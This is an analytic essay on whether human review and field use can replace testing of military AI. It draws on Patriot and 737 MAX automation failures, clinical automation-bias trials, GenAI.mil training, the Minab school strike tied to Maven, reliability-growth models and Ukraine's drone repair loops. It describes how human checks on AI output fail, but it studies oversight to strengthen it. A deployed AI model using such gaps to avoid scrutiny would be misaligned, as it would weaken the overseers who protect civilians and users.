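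Hawley also came to doubt that any training could be enough. People are bad at watching a machine through hours of routine and then stepping in within seconds, and he called reliable supervision of complex automation "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and was teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But it had not lengthened the training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

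### The 737 MAX

Pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX did not know about MCAS, an automatic function that Boeing had left out of their manuals. MCAS pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018, a false sensor reading triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight. The crew could not regain control, and all 189 people on board died.

Boeing and the American regulator then told pilots how to respond. Five months later, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew began the recommended procedure but could not recover, and 157 people died.

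MCAS, like Patriot, was conventional automation. Its designers could work out from its rules how it would respond to a false sensor reading, so Boeing could have warned pilots without first seeing the behaviour in a test. Engineers can rarely predict a machine-learning system's behaviour this way, so it is harder to learn how AI systems fail.

### Experiments with trained users

Some of the most relevant experiments on trained users come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

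The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9%. Faulty advice lowered the score by 14 percentage points, and the accuracy of the doctors' first-choice diagnosis by 18.3 points, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the score on those cases fell by about 28 points.

AI-Rx attributes the gap to AI exposure and concludes that education is not the problem. But both groups had training and AI advice. The trial shows that 20 hours of AI literacy training did not protect doctors from bad advice. It cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. It also did not test whether knowing where the model fails would help, since the course did not teach doctors which of these cases the model would get wrong.

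AI literacy may do more to help people benefit from good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked on up to six cases in an hour. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. One proposed explanation was that the doctors had little practice with such models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later work suggesting that doctors may gain more from a model when they are also trained in AI literacy.

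A little knowledge may also make people rely on AI too much. In a survey experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries make identification decisions in a national-security scenario. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice slightly. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The study compared people with different backgrounds, so it does not prove that a short course would cause over-reliance. But it is a reason to measure how people behave after a course instead of counting how many completed it.

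Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, designed a trial of a different remedy that told doctors how accurate the model generally was and showed them a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. All 72 doctors had AI training that included at least 10 hours of structured instruction. The remedy gives users something like knowledge of when the model fails, at the time they need it. It also depends on testing, because someone has to measure the model's accuracy before it can be displayed and check that the confidence signal is reliable.

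None of these doctors faced the conditions of a Patriot crew. In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Hay argues that nobody knows how far soldiers in combat will defer to AI, and that the Army should find out through experiments at its combat training centres. For example, it could compare the errors of rested and sleep-deprived units.

### Training for GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's current training task is far larger than Patriot's. The department opened GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models, on December 9, 2025, and Hegseth told every member of the department to log in, learn it and start using it immediately. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said it had 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). By September, more than two million people had used the platform in a single week (Graham,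 *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

At the launch, the War Department (2025) promised free training "designed to build confidence in using AI", but more confidence helps only people who trust the tool too little. According to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), officials and service members said about a week later that the Pentagon had yet to release formal training or comprehensive guides, beyond a ban on uploading personal data.

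By default, the tool drew on stored web pages, which a defense official told DefenseScoop was "catastrophic for accuracy" in work that needs verifiable sources. Users could turn this off, but the official said most would not know to look for the setting. The War Department had presented web search as a way to make the tool's answers more reliable. Both may be right for different tasks, and a test on typical military questions could show which tasks are better with the setting off.

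By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training, and there was a waiting list. That is one for every 30 users, though the figure may leave out people who took other courses. The Marine Corps has ordered all Marines to complete a 45-minute online course by the end of 2026. Its spokesman said the course promotes awareness of the tool rather than technical expertise, according to Military Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end* (2026). At an Air Force workshop described in Highland's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*, instructors taught people to write prompts and build agents, and reminded them that they remained responsible for checking the output. In MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*, the Marine Corps' AI lead called training the key to "driving the adoption" of the platform.

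This is procedural training and AI literacy, which may be enough for many of the platform's uses. Michael said the users were average employees rather than soldiers in combat, and compared the rules to those for a web browser. Someone who asks for a draft job description can tell whether it is any good. But Michael also expects more advanced uses, and users may need failure knowledge before they rely on the tool to assess the risks of a rifle range or the weather for a drone flight.

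The platform also makes it harder to teach operators centrally how their agents fail, because users had built more than 100,000 specialized agents by June. Each can fail in its own way, and often only its builder can find out how. The workshop's example was an agent that answers questions about uniform rules. If that agent were wrong one time in ten, its builder would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one error by asking it 30 varied questions with known answers. An instructor could teach this check in an afternoon, and people could use it on any agent they built later.

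### When the model changes

What operators know about a system's failures goes out of date when the system changes. An update can remove a weakness, leaving operators to waste time checking for a problem that no longer exists. More dangerously, an update can introduce errors in tasks where operators have learned to trust the system.

Suppose a model gets 98% of summaries right but only 70% of calculations. Instructors teach staff to check every calculation and accept the summaries. An update then raises the model's accuracy on calculations to 95% but lowers it on summaries to 92%. If staff use the model equally for both tasks, its average accuracy rises from 84% to 93.5%. But staff who follow their training will now accept eight wrong summaries in every 100 instead of two.

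An update meant to correct known faults can require more training than operators receive. After 2003, the Army developed new Patriot software to fix many of the problems that had contributed to the shootdowns. Hawley and his colleagues watched a unit prepare for the software's operational test. The soldiers completed the training events but did not meet the performance goals, and during the test, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. Army evaluators concluded that the current training standard did not prepare operators for the software's demands.

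Changes to the controls can also lead experienced operators to make mistakes. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker, and 10 sailors died. *Machine Failing* (2024) quotes the Navy's review, which criticized designers for adding automation without considering its effect on people trained on older equipment.

GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. A user who had learned where Gemini tended to fail had little reason to expect the others to fail in the same places. In May, the Marines announced a 45-minute course and gave everyone more than seven months to finish it. On that schedule, a course on one model's particular failures would be out of date before everyone finished if vendors replaced the model every few months.

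A short notice with each update would be more practical than a new course. Testers could run the new model on the cases the old one failed and a sample of those it handled well, then tell users which advice has changed. This takes users much less time, but it still requires testing every version.

### Learning by using the tool

Supporters of rapid fielding reply that operators learn fastest by using a system. Michael credits GenAI.mil's growth to simply giving people access to the tool, since many already used similar ones at home. Josh Marcuse of Google, which supplies the platform's first model, said at the Air Force workshop that AI "isn't learned from a slide deck". Google gains when more people use its product, but there is evidence for Marcuse's view. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a Pentagon team that built an agent in a tent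 beside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. The agent cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and the team enlisted the unit's officers to spread its use. A classroom course would probably not have shown the team what those soldiers needed.

Hawley agrees that crews must learn from experience when to trust a system, but he wants that experience to include hard cases that stretch their skills, which are rare in routine use. If a system errs one time in 100 and a soldier uses it 20 times a month, the soldier has an 82% chance of encountering no errors in a given month. Soldiers also learn from an error only if they recognize it. A clerk can see that a letter is badly written, and a drone pilot can see a miss, but an analyst may never find out that the software overlooked a tank.

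Early success can lead operators to trust a system too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and unusually error-prone, so the figures do not predict error rates in a real clinic.

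Instructors can teach operators about known failures by having them practise on recorded cases, with the failures mixed in among routine cases and no warning of which is which. After each case, the operators would learn whether they had been right to accept the output. The Defense Science Board wanted similar training for Patriot crews, with confusing scenarios that contained surprises. Hawley notes that extreme situations are the hardest to simulate. A unit with little time could start with the first ten failures its testers record and add new ones as users report them.

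## Whether a human reviewer makes up for missing tests

An army that skips testing an AI system can still require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. Supporters of fast fielding often argue that this makes an untested system safe enough, because the reviewer will stop its mistakes.

For some uses, a human reviewer can make up for missing tests. A clerk who asks a chatbot for a routine letter reads it before sending it, and a bad draft wastes a minute or two. The clerk has time to check the letter, knows from other sources what it should say, knows roughly what can go wrong, and is free to throw the draft away. Review can make up for missing tests only when all four conditions hold, and an officer who approves targets on the first night of a war may have none of them.

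### What a reviewer lets through

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. The table shows the results for three different reviewers, assuming each approves all 900 correct recommendations.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors let through | Approved recommendations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Catches 30% of errors | 30 | 70 | 7.2% |
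| Sees only the stale data the system used, and catches 2% | 2 | 98 | 9.8% |

Even a careful reviewer can catch an error only if the information available to them reveals it. The catch rate is therefore the share of errors that are visible multiplied by the share of visible errors that the reviewer notices. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors, 60 of which come from out-of-date records, and the reviewer has only those records to check against. A reviewer who notices 80% of the other 40 errors catches 32 and misses 68. A reviewer who notices all 40 still misses the 60 that come from the records.

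Adding a second reviewer has the same limit, so a long chain of approvals can look much safer than it is. If two people each catch 80% of all errors independently, only about four of the 100 get past both. But if both rely on the same stale records, the second reviewer only reduces the 68 errors to about 62.

Rejecting more recommendations does not help by itself. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who rejects half of them at random will, on average, stop 50 errors but also discard 450 correct recommendations, and 10% of the rest will still be wrong. Reviewers add value only when they are more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a correct one, which is what calibrated reliance means.

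Without tests, nobody knows which row of the table applies or whether the system makes 100 errors or 300. At 300 errors, even the best of these reviewers would let 60 through. The operator and the system form a human-machine team, and the reviewer's catch rate is as untested as the software.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It takes two forms. In one, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst approves a machine's identification of a tractor as a tank. In the other, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The second form is harder to notice because there is no output to question.

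Monitoring also weakens situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. People who do a task themselves update that understanding as they work. In their review of research on supervision, Richard and colleagues describe how people who watch a machine do the task take in information more passively, notice failures later and need time to understand the situation before they can step in. They cite a 2014 analysis by Onnasch and others, which found that more automation improved routine performance and often lowered workload, but made people worse at recovering when the automation failed. An evaluation that covers only normal days would therefore make the human-machine team look better than it is.

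Experience only partly helps. In studies of people supervising remote vehicles, the time available to intervene was consistently among the best predictors of how well they took over, and it often mattered more than experience. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had less than 10 seconds to intervene.

Rare errors are also harder to find than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images much like those from a baggage scanner. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of the errors as the system improves. Fewer errors would still get through in total. In 1,000 recommendations, a reviewer who misses 7% of 500 errors lets 35 through,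 while one who misses 30% of 10 errors lets three through. But that improvement comes from the system, and a buyer who expects the reviewer to keep catching 93% of errors, a rate measured when errors were common, will be too optimistic.

### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, puts the dead at 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian casualties, lists at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.

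The most detailed account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which appears in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It is based partly on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who described a series of small failures, any of which someone could have corrected.

The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American records still listed the site as military. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school had walls and entrances separating it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times.

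At least one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database that planners use to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years without updating its entry.

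Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that before the war, databases also carried warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

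The rush came from the size of the opening attack. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. They hit more than 3,000 in the first days, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder. Planners did most of the checking beforehand, but that was rushed too. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings.

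AI helped them keep up. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, and Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. According to Military Times, Maven uses Anthropic's language model, Claude, to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. The Minab site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

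It then passed through several human reviews, which in past operations involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. According to The New Indian Express, confidence that the site was military stayed high from one stage to the next. If each reviewer started from the same database entry, their agreement was little better evidence than one person's opinion, and a legal justification drafted from that entry would have added no evidence.

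Teams that work to reduce civilian harm had routinely reviewed such targets in recent years, although no rule required it. Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90% across the Pentagon, and the one at US Central Command, which ran the war, went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and because planners had decided not to involve the team. It is uncertain whether a review would have spotted the school.

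The second check, target vetting, is optional and tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign, but it is not publicly known whether anyone vetted this target.

### What staff expected of Maven

Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ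 from what the contract says.

Palantir's denial and the officials' account can both be true, because software can work as the contract requires and still mislead people who think it does more. If staff believed that Maven would flag old intelligence, they would have taken a missing flag to mean that the entry was current. This is the second form of automation bias, and it may have made the other reviewers less careful, since each could assume that someone or something else had checked the date.

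A very small test would have corrected the belief. Staff could have entered 20 sites they knew had outdated records and seen how many Maven flagged. If it had flagged none, they would have learned in an afternoon that they had to check the dates themselves.

Three of the four conditions for effective review appear to have been weak at Minab. Reviewers were short of time, relied on a shared record, and in some cases misunderstood what the software would catch. The fourth condition, the authority to refuse, is harder to assess. CNN's sources said commanders set aside general warnings about old data, which is different from overruling a reviewer's objection to this particular target.

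The lack of independent information probably mattered most. Earlier reviewers had approved the site over several years, and reviewers might have approved it again even with another week if they had only the same entry. With a recent satellite image and an internet search, someone would have had a good chance of finding the school in five minutes.

### People, AI and the disputed record

Early accounts of the Iran school strike blamed people. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited former military officials who blamed old data compiled by humans. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on a target list. Lawfare argued that using AI in targeting was not the problem.

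Much of this still stands after Bloomberg's investigation. People wrote the entry and failed to correct it. No public evidence shows that any AI model changed the Minab site's classification or concluded on its own that the site was military. Similar errors happened long before AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers misidentified the building, and the databases meant to catch such a mistake did not show that the embassy had moved.

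But even if people were to blame, this case weakens the argument for human review, which relies on people to catch whatever goes wrong, including bad data that enters the system. Here they did not catch it. The later evidence also indicates that AI contributed to two conditions that made the error harder to catch: the pace of the work and the false expectation that software was checking the intelligence.

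According to Semafor, human reviewers would normally look over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they would ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images for changes. The software might well have found the new walls, but reviewers would request it only if they already suspected a problem. Running the comparison on every target and having people examine the differences would be a better way to catch records that look sound but are wrong.

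On September 17, a United Nations fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the nearby base. The mission also found that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, and that its failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target was reckless, not just negligent. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

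The UN and Bloomberg accounts differ in some details. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* says the mission found that the United States acted on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials Bloomberg cited described a Revolutionary Guard facility on a list of first-day targets. Both could be true, but a report that a commander is present may leave a reviewer only hours to check it, while a building on a list can wait for a new photograph.

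The Pentagon's report could settle such questions, but the Pentagon had not published its conclusions by late November, according to ABC Color. An officer from outside Central Command had delivered the findings in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". An American official told CNN that the need to examine failures going back years had caused the delay. Cohen found that Central Command had shared what investigators learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes. For now, the account of how staff relied on Maven rests on officials who spoke anonymously and could not share everything they knew.

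### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

Human-AI combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In an experiment on classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while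 people who are worse at it than the AI override good answers and accept bad ones.

It is difficult to replace testing with a human reviewer, because whether review helps depends on whether the reviewer or the software is better at the task, and a buyer has to test both to find out. If the software is much better than the reviewers, requiring them to approve every output may add errors.

Combining people and AI reduced performance on average in tasks where people chose among options, as most approval work requires. Performance was better when people and AI created something, such as text or images, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no clear difference. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they include few of the language models that armed forces now use. Many also tested ordinary volunteers,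 who may review less well than trained analysts.

Hernström and colleagues (2025) report better results from the Swedish MASAI trial in *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial*. About 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, the usual practice, or with the help of AI. The software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest, with suspicious areas marked. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other, and the AI-supported group required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. False alarms were about as common in both groups.

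The radiologists in the trial had most of what the Minab reviewers lacked. They were already expert at the task, and they looked at the mammogram itself, so they could disagree with the score based on the original evidence. The software also directed their effort to the riskiest cases, whereas Maven gave more targets to fewer checkers. Researchers had studied the software on past mammograms before the trial began, so the result supports human review as an addition to testing.

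The US Air Force has obtained the most favourable military results. In 2025 it ran a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which battle managers worked with AI tools that proposed plans. One was the exercise in which the tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, not all of them workable. The Air Force reported that in the third experiment, people working without AI took about 19 minutes to produce solutions, and only 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool reached 97%, and the tools produced recommendations up to 90% faster.

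If those figures held in real operations, even a poor reviewer would be good enough. The best tool would produce three bad plans in every 100, and a reviewer who caught only one would leave two. People working alone would produce 52. A commander who refused the tool because its reviewers were imperfect would be making a serious mistake.

The comparison somewhat favors the machines, because it sets the best of several tools against human teams in general, and a tool that came first in one experiment may owe part of its lead to luck. The Air Force also ran the experiment itself, on prepared problems. More importantly, "viable" describes how well a plan fits the situation as the scenario presents it. A plan to strike the Minab site could have had the right aircraft, weapon and timing and passed as tactically valid. The DASH results are good evidence that AI can help people plan quickly from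 correct information, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone will notice when the information is wrong.

### Designs that help reviewers catch errors

Reviewers are more likely to think for themselves if they commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design, and others that made people ask for the AI's advice or wait for it, on 199 people making decisions about nutrition. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But people liked them least, so a unit that judges a tool by how much its operators enjoy or use it would probably remove them.

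For targeting, blind review could mean showing an analyst a recent image without the label and asking what the building is. At three minutes an image, 1,000 targets would take 50 hours, or five hours for ten analysts. Even the compressed timetable before the Iran war might have allowed that. The label may have mattered at Minab. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. Older commercial images already showed the painted walls and the soccer pitch. A reviewer who has just read "naval facility" may pay little attention to a soccer pitch, since bases have them too. Blind review would still miss a civilian building that looks like a barracks, and it needs an image good enough to show the difference.

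Explanations are a less dependable remedy. Richard and colleagues report that showing operators more about how a system works tends to improve their awareness and performance, but some displays add to their mental load. An explanation can also increase over-reliance by making a wrong answer seem more plausible. Showing reviewers facts they can check, such as the date of the newest image and the name of the database each label came from, avoids much of this problem.

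Ordinary software can do some of the checking before a person reviews a target. It could hold any target whose record nobody has verified in the past year, or compare each location with public maps and pass conflicts to an analyst, as some targeting experts have proposed. A hold works better than a warning because it stops the strike until someone acts. Commanders would still need a way to release a target in an emergency, but the system could require a named officer to give a reason each time. If commanders at Minab had needed to release hundreds of targets one by one, they would at least have seen how much of their list was out of date.

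After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said they have already caught some anomalies. The functions are probably an improvement, but because their miss rate is unknown, they could strengthen the belief that misled staff in the first place. If they catch half of all stale records, for example, a target without a flag still needs checking, but staff may be less inclined to check it now that they have a real reason to expect flags.

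A unit also has to match the rate of recommendations to the number of reviewers. A reviewer who needs 12 minutes per target can check 40 in an eight-hour shift, so 1,000 targets take 25 reviewer shifts. With ten reviewers for one shift, the unit can check 400 targets properly or give all 1,000 less than five minutes each. It may do better to check the 400 most likely to be wrong or to harm civilians, and postpone the rest. Faster software does not raise this limit, and a commander who wants more targets from the same reviewers is accepting that they will catch a smaller share of the errors.

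The most direct way to learn whether review works is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. A targeting staff could do it in rehearsals by mixing known schools and clinics with real military sites. If reviewers caught 24 of 30 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably lie between about 63% and 90%. If they caught 80 of 100, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%. Either result would distinguish a good reviewer from one who catches 30%. To expose the problem at Minab, the planted errors would have to include records that look sound but are out of date, since reviewers may do well on obvious mistakes and still miss all of these.

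Planted errors would also help a commander tell whether a high approval rate reflects a good system or an inattentive reviewer. Richard and colleagues recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it as well.

Reviewers with good information still need to be able to refuse a target. According to Military Times, Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, said that a commander will ultimately be held responsible for a strike, "not a machine or a software engineer". That responsibility gives commanders a reason to want good reviews, but it does not protect a junior analyst who delays a target on the first night of a war. A rule that keeps a doubtful target off the list until someone resolves the doubt would help more, because the analyst would only need to raise a question, and the person who wanted the strike would have to answer it.

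## Whether use in the field can replace testing

Supporters of rapid fielding can accept that reviewers will miss some errors and still argue against waiting for tests, because they consider real use the best test. A test range has no live enemy. Testers can jam a drone's radio link, but they have to guess how the enemy will do it, and the enemy may switch methods a month later. Use also produces evidence faster. A unit that stages 20 test flights a day needs a month to complete 600, while an army that flies 10,000 missions a month completes 600 in two days. If engineers can repair faults within days, an army that starts with a mediocre system may soon have a better one than an army still waiting for test results.

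Ukraine is the main example. Developers there changed Delta, the army's system for sharing a live picture of the battlefield, while units were using it in combat. Kreps notes that updates arrived in days rather than months. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, describes precise, mass-produced systems as a key reason for Ukraine's gains in 2026, after a year of Russian advances. Frontline operators often say, "If it works here, it will work anywhere," according to Defense Daily.

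The argument depends on failures being noticed, explained and fixed. Suppose the software that marks armoured vehicles in drone video misses a tank under a camouflage net. Someone has to notice the mistake, which may not happen until the tank fires, and the crew and anyone else it endangered have to survive. The crew then has to save the video and record which version of the software they were running. An engineer has to work out that the net caused the miss, rather than the light or a dirty lens. The finding has to reach people who have the skill, the data and a reason to change the software.

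If each of the first four steps succeeds 80% of the time, engineers will fix the cause of about 41 failures in 100. If crews notice only a fifth of the failures, that number drops to about 10, no matter how fast the engineers work. Records are the easiest step to improve. Kreps wants every AI recommendation to carry the time, the model version, the confidence threshold and the supporting evidence, because commanders cannot diagnose mistakes without them.

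### How reliability grows

Engineers have a standard model for a system that improves as people find and fix its faults:

N(t) = λt^β

N(t) is the expected number of failures in the first t hours of operation, and λ is the number expected in the first hour. If β is 1, the failure rate is constant. If β is below 1, failures become less frequent over time, and if it is above 1, they become more frequent.

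With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the expected number of failures is the square root of the hours, so there are 10 failures by 100 hours and 20 by 400. The failure rate at any moment is the slope of the curve, λβt^(β−1), and the mean time between failures is 1 divided by that rate. At 100 hours the rate is 0.05 failures per hour, or one every 20 hours. (Dividing 100 hours by 10 failures gives only 10 hours, because that average includes the worse early period.)

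| Hours of use | Failures so far | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20 hours |
| 400 | 20 | 40 hours |
| 1,600 | 40 | 80 hours |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 hours |

On this curve, doubling the time between failures takes four times as many hours and twice as many failures. A large force can accumulate the hours quickly. A hundred drones that fly four hours each reach 400 hours in a day, although those hours count towards a single curve only if the units pool their failure records and every drone gets every repair. The failures are harder to avoid. An army may accept 100 failures in cheap drones, but few commanders would accept even two in an air defence system that can shoot down friendly aircraft.

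The model describes improvement but does not guarantee it. If nobody repairs anything, β stays at 1. A drop in reporting can also be mistaken for improvement. Suppose a system fails once every 10 hours and never gets better. Soldiers report all 10 failures in the first 100 hours, then grow tired of filling in forms and report only 10 of the 30 failures in the next 300 hours. Their records show 10 failures by 100 hours and 20 by 400, the same as if the system's time between failures had doubled.

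Replacing the AI model can undo reliability gains from use in the field. Repairs to the airframe and radio remain, but the new model may bring back old faults and add others. If every model follows the curve above and the vendor supplies a new one every 100 hours, the unit will have 40 failures by 400 hours instead of 20, and the mean time between failures will never exceed 20 hours.

Even a better model can fail more often at first. Suppose that at 400 hours the vendor offers a model with half the λ, which fails half as often as the old one did at the same age. The new model will fail about five times in its first 100 hours, while the old one would have failed only two or three more times. The new model's extra failures are not offset until it has run for about 700 hours, so if the vendor replaces it before then, the unit will have had more failures than if it had kept the old one. The unit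 can avoid some of these failures by running each new model on recordings of earlier failures before using it, but that is a form of testing.

### How Ukrainian units and makers exchange fixes

Ukraine comes closest to meeting the conditions for learning from use, at least with small drones. *Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop* (Buchatskiy and Honcharuk, 2026) describes how a platoon commander can send a manufacturer a 15-second video of a ground robot's failure and, "in ideal conditions", receive a software patch or modified hardware within days. Some companies send service teams to the front to find the fault. Brigades also have their own laboratories. The 3rd Assault Brigade's laboratory developed a drone with a range of more than 50 kilometres, which a manufacturer then mass-produced.

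Soldiers can also influence what the army buys. Brave1, the government's defence innovation cluster, has an online platform where they order and review equipment from their personal phones. According to Columbia University's school of international affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2026), more than 1,500 units can buy for themselves, and orders arrive within seven days on average. A manufacturer whose drones keep failing can therefore lose orders quickly, but repairing a fault may take longer than delivering a product. Columbia SIPA also considers the platform incompatible with current American classification practices.

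Access to data helps engineers improve a model in response to complaints. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, which makes retraining quick. Military authorities can select relevant data from the defence ministry's larger collection and let companies train models on it in a protected environment.

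Buchatskiy and Honcharuk say that companies focused on selling to Western governments tend to respond more slowly, because Ukraine isn't their main market. The slower ones lock their production batches for months, test on their own ranges with their own pilots, and release updates on their own schedules. A company may win American or European government orders even if Ukrainian units are dissatisfied with its product.

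Soldiers do much of the remaining work. Some brigades rework up to half the drones they receive before using them, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*, and units sometimes wait months for equipment that is already outdated when it arrives. The feedback loop is a form of quality control, as the article describes it, but soldiers who rebuild drones have less time for other duties. The arrangement is workable partly because a small attack drone costs $300 to $400 and its pilot sits some distance away, so the crew can usually try another if one crashes.

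### Reported hit rates

AI guidance, used when jamming cuts a drone's radio link, spread quickly through this system. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the guidance's large-scale use to 2025 for small short-range drones and to 2026 for winged drones that attack supply convoys well behind the front.

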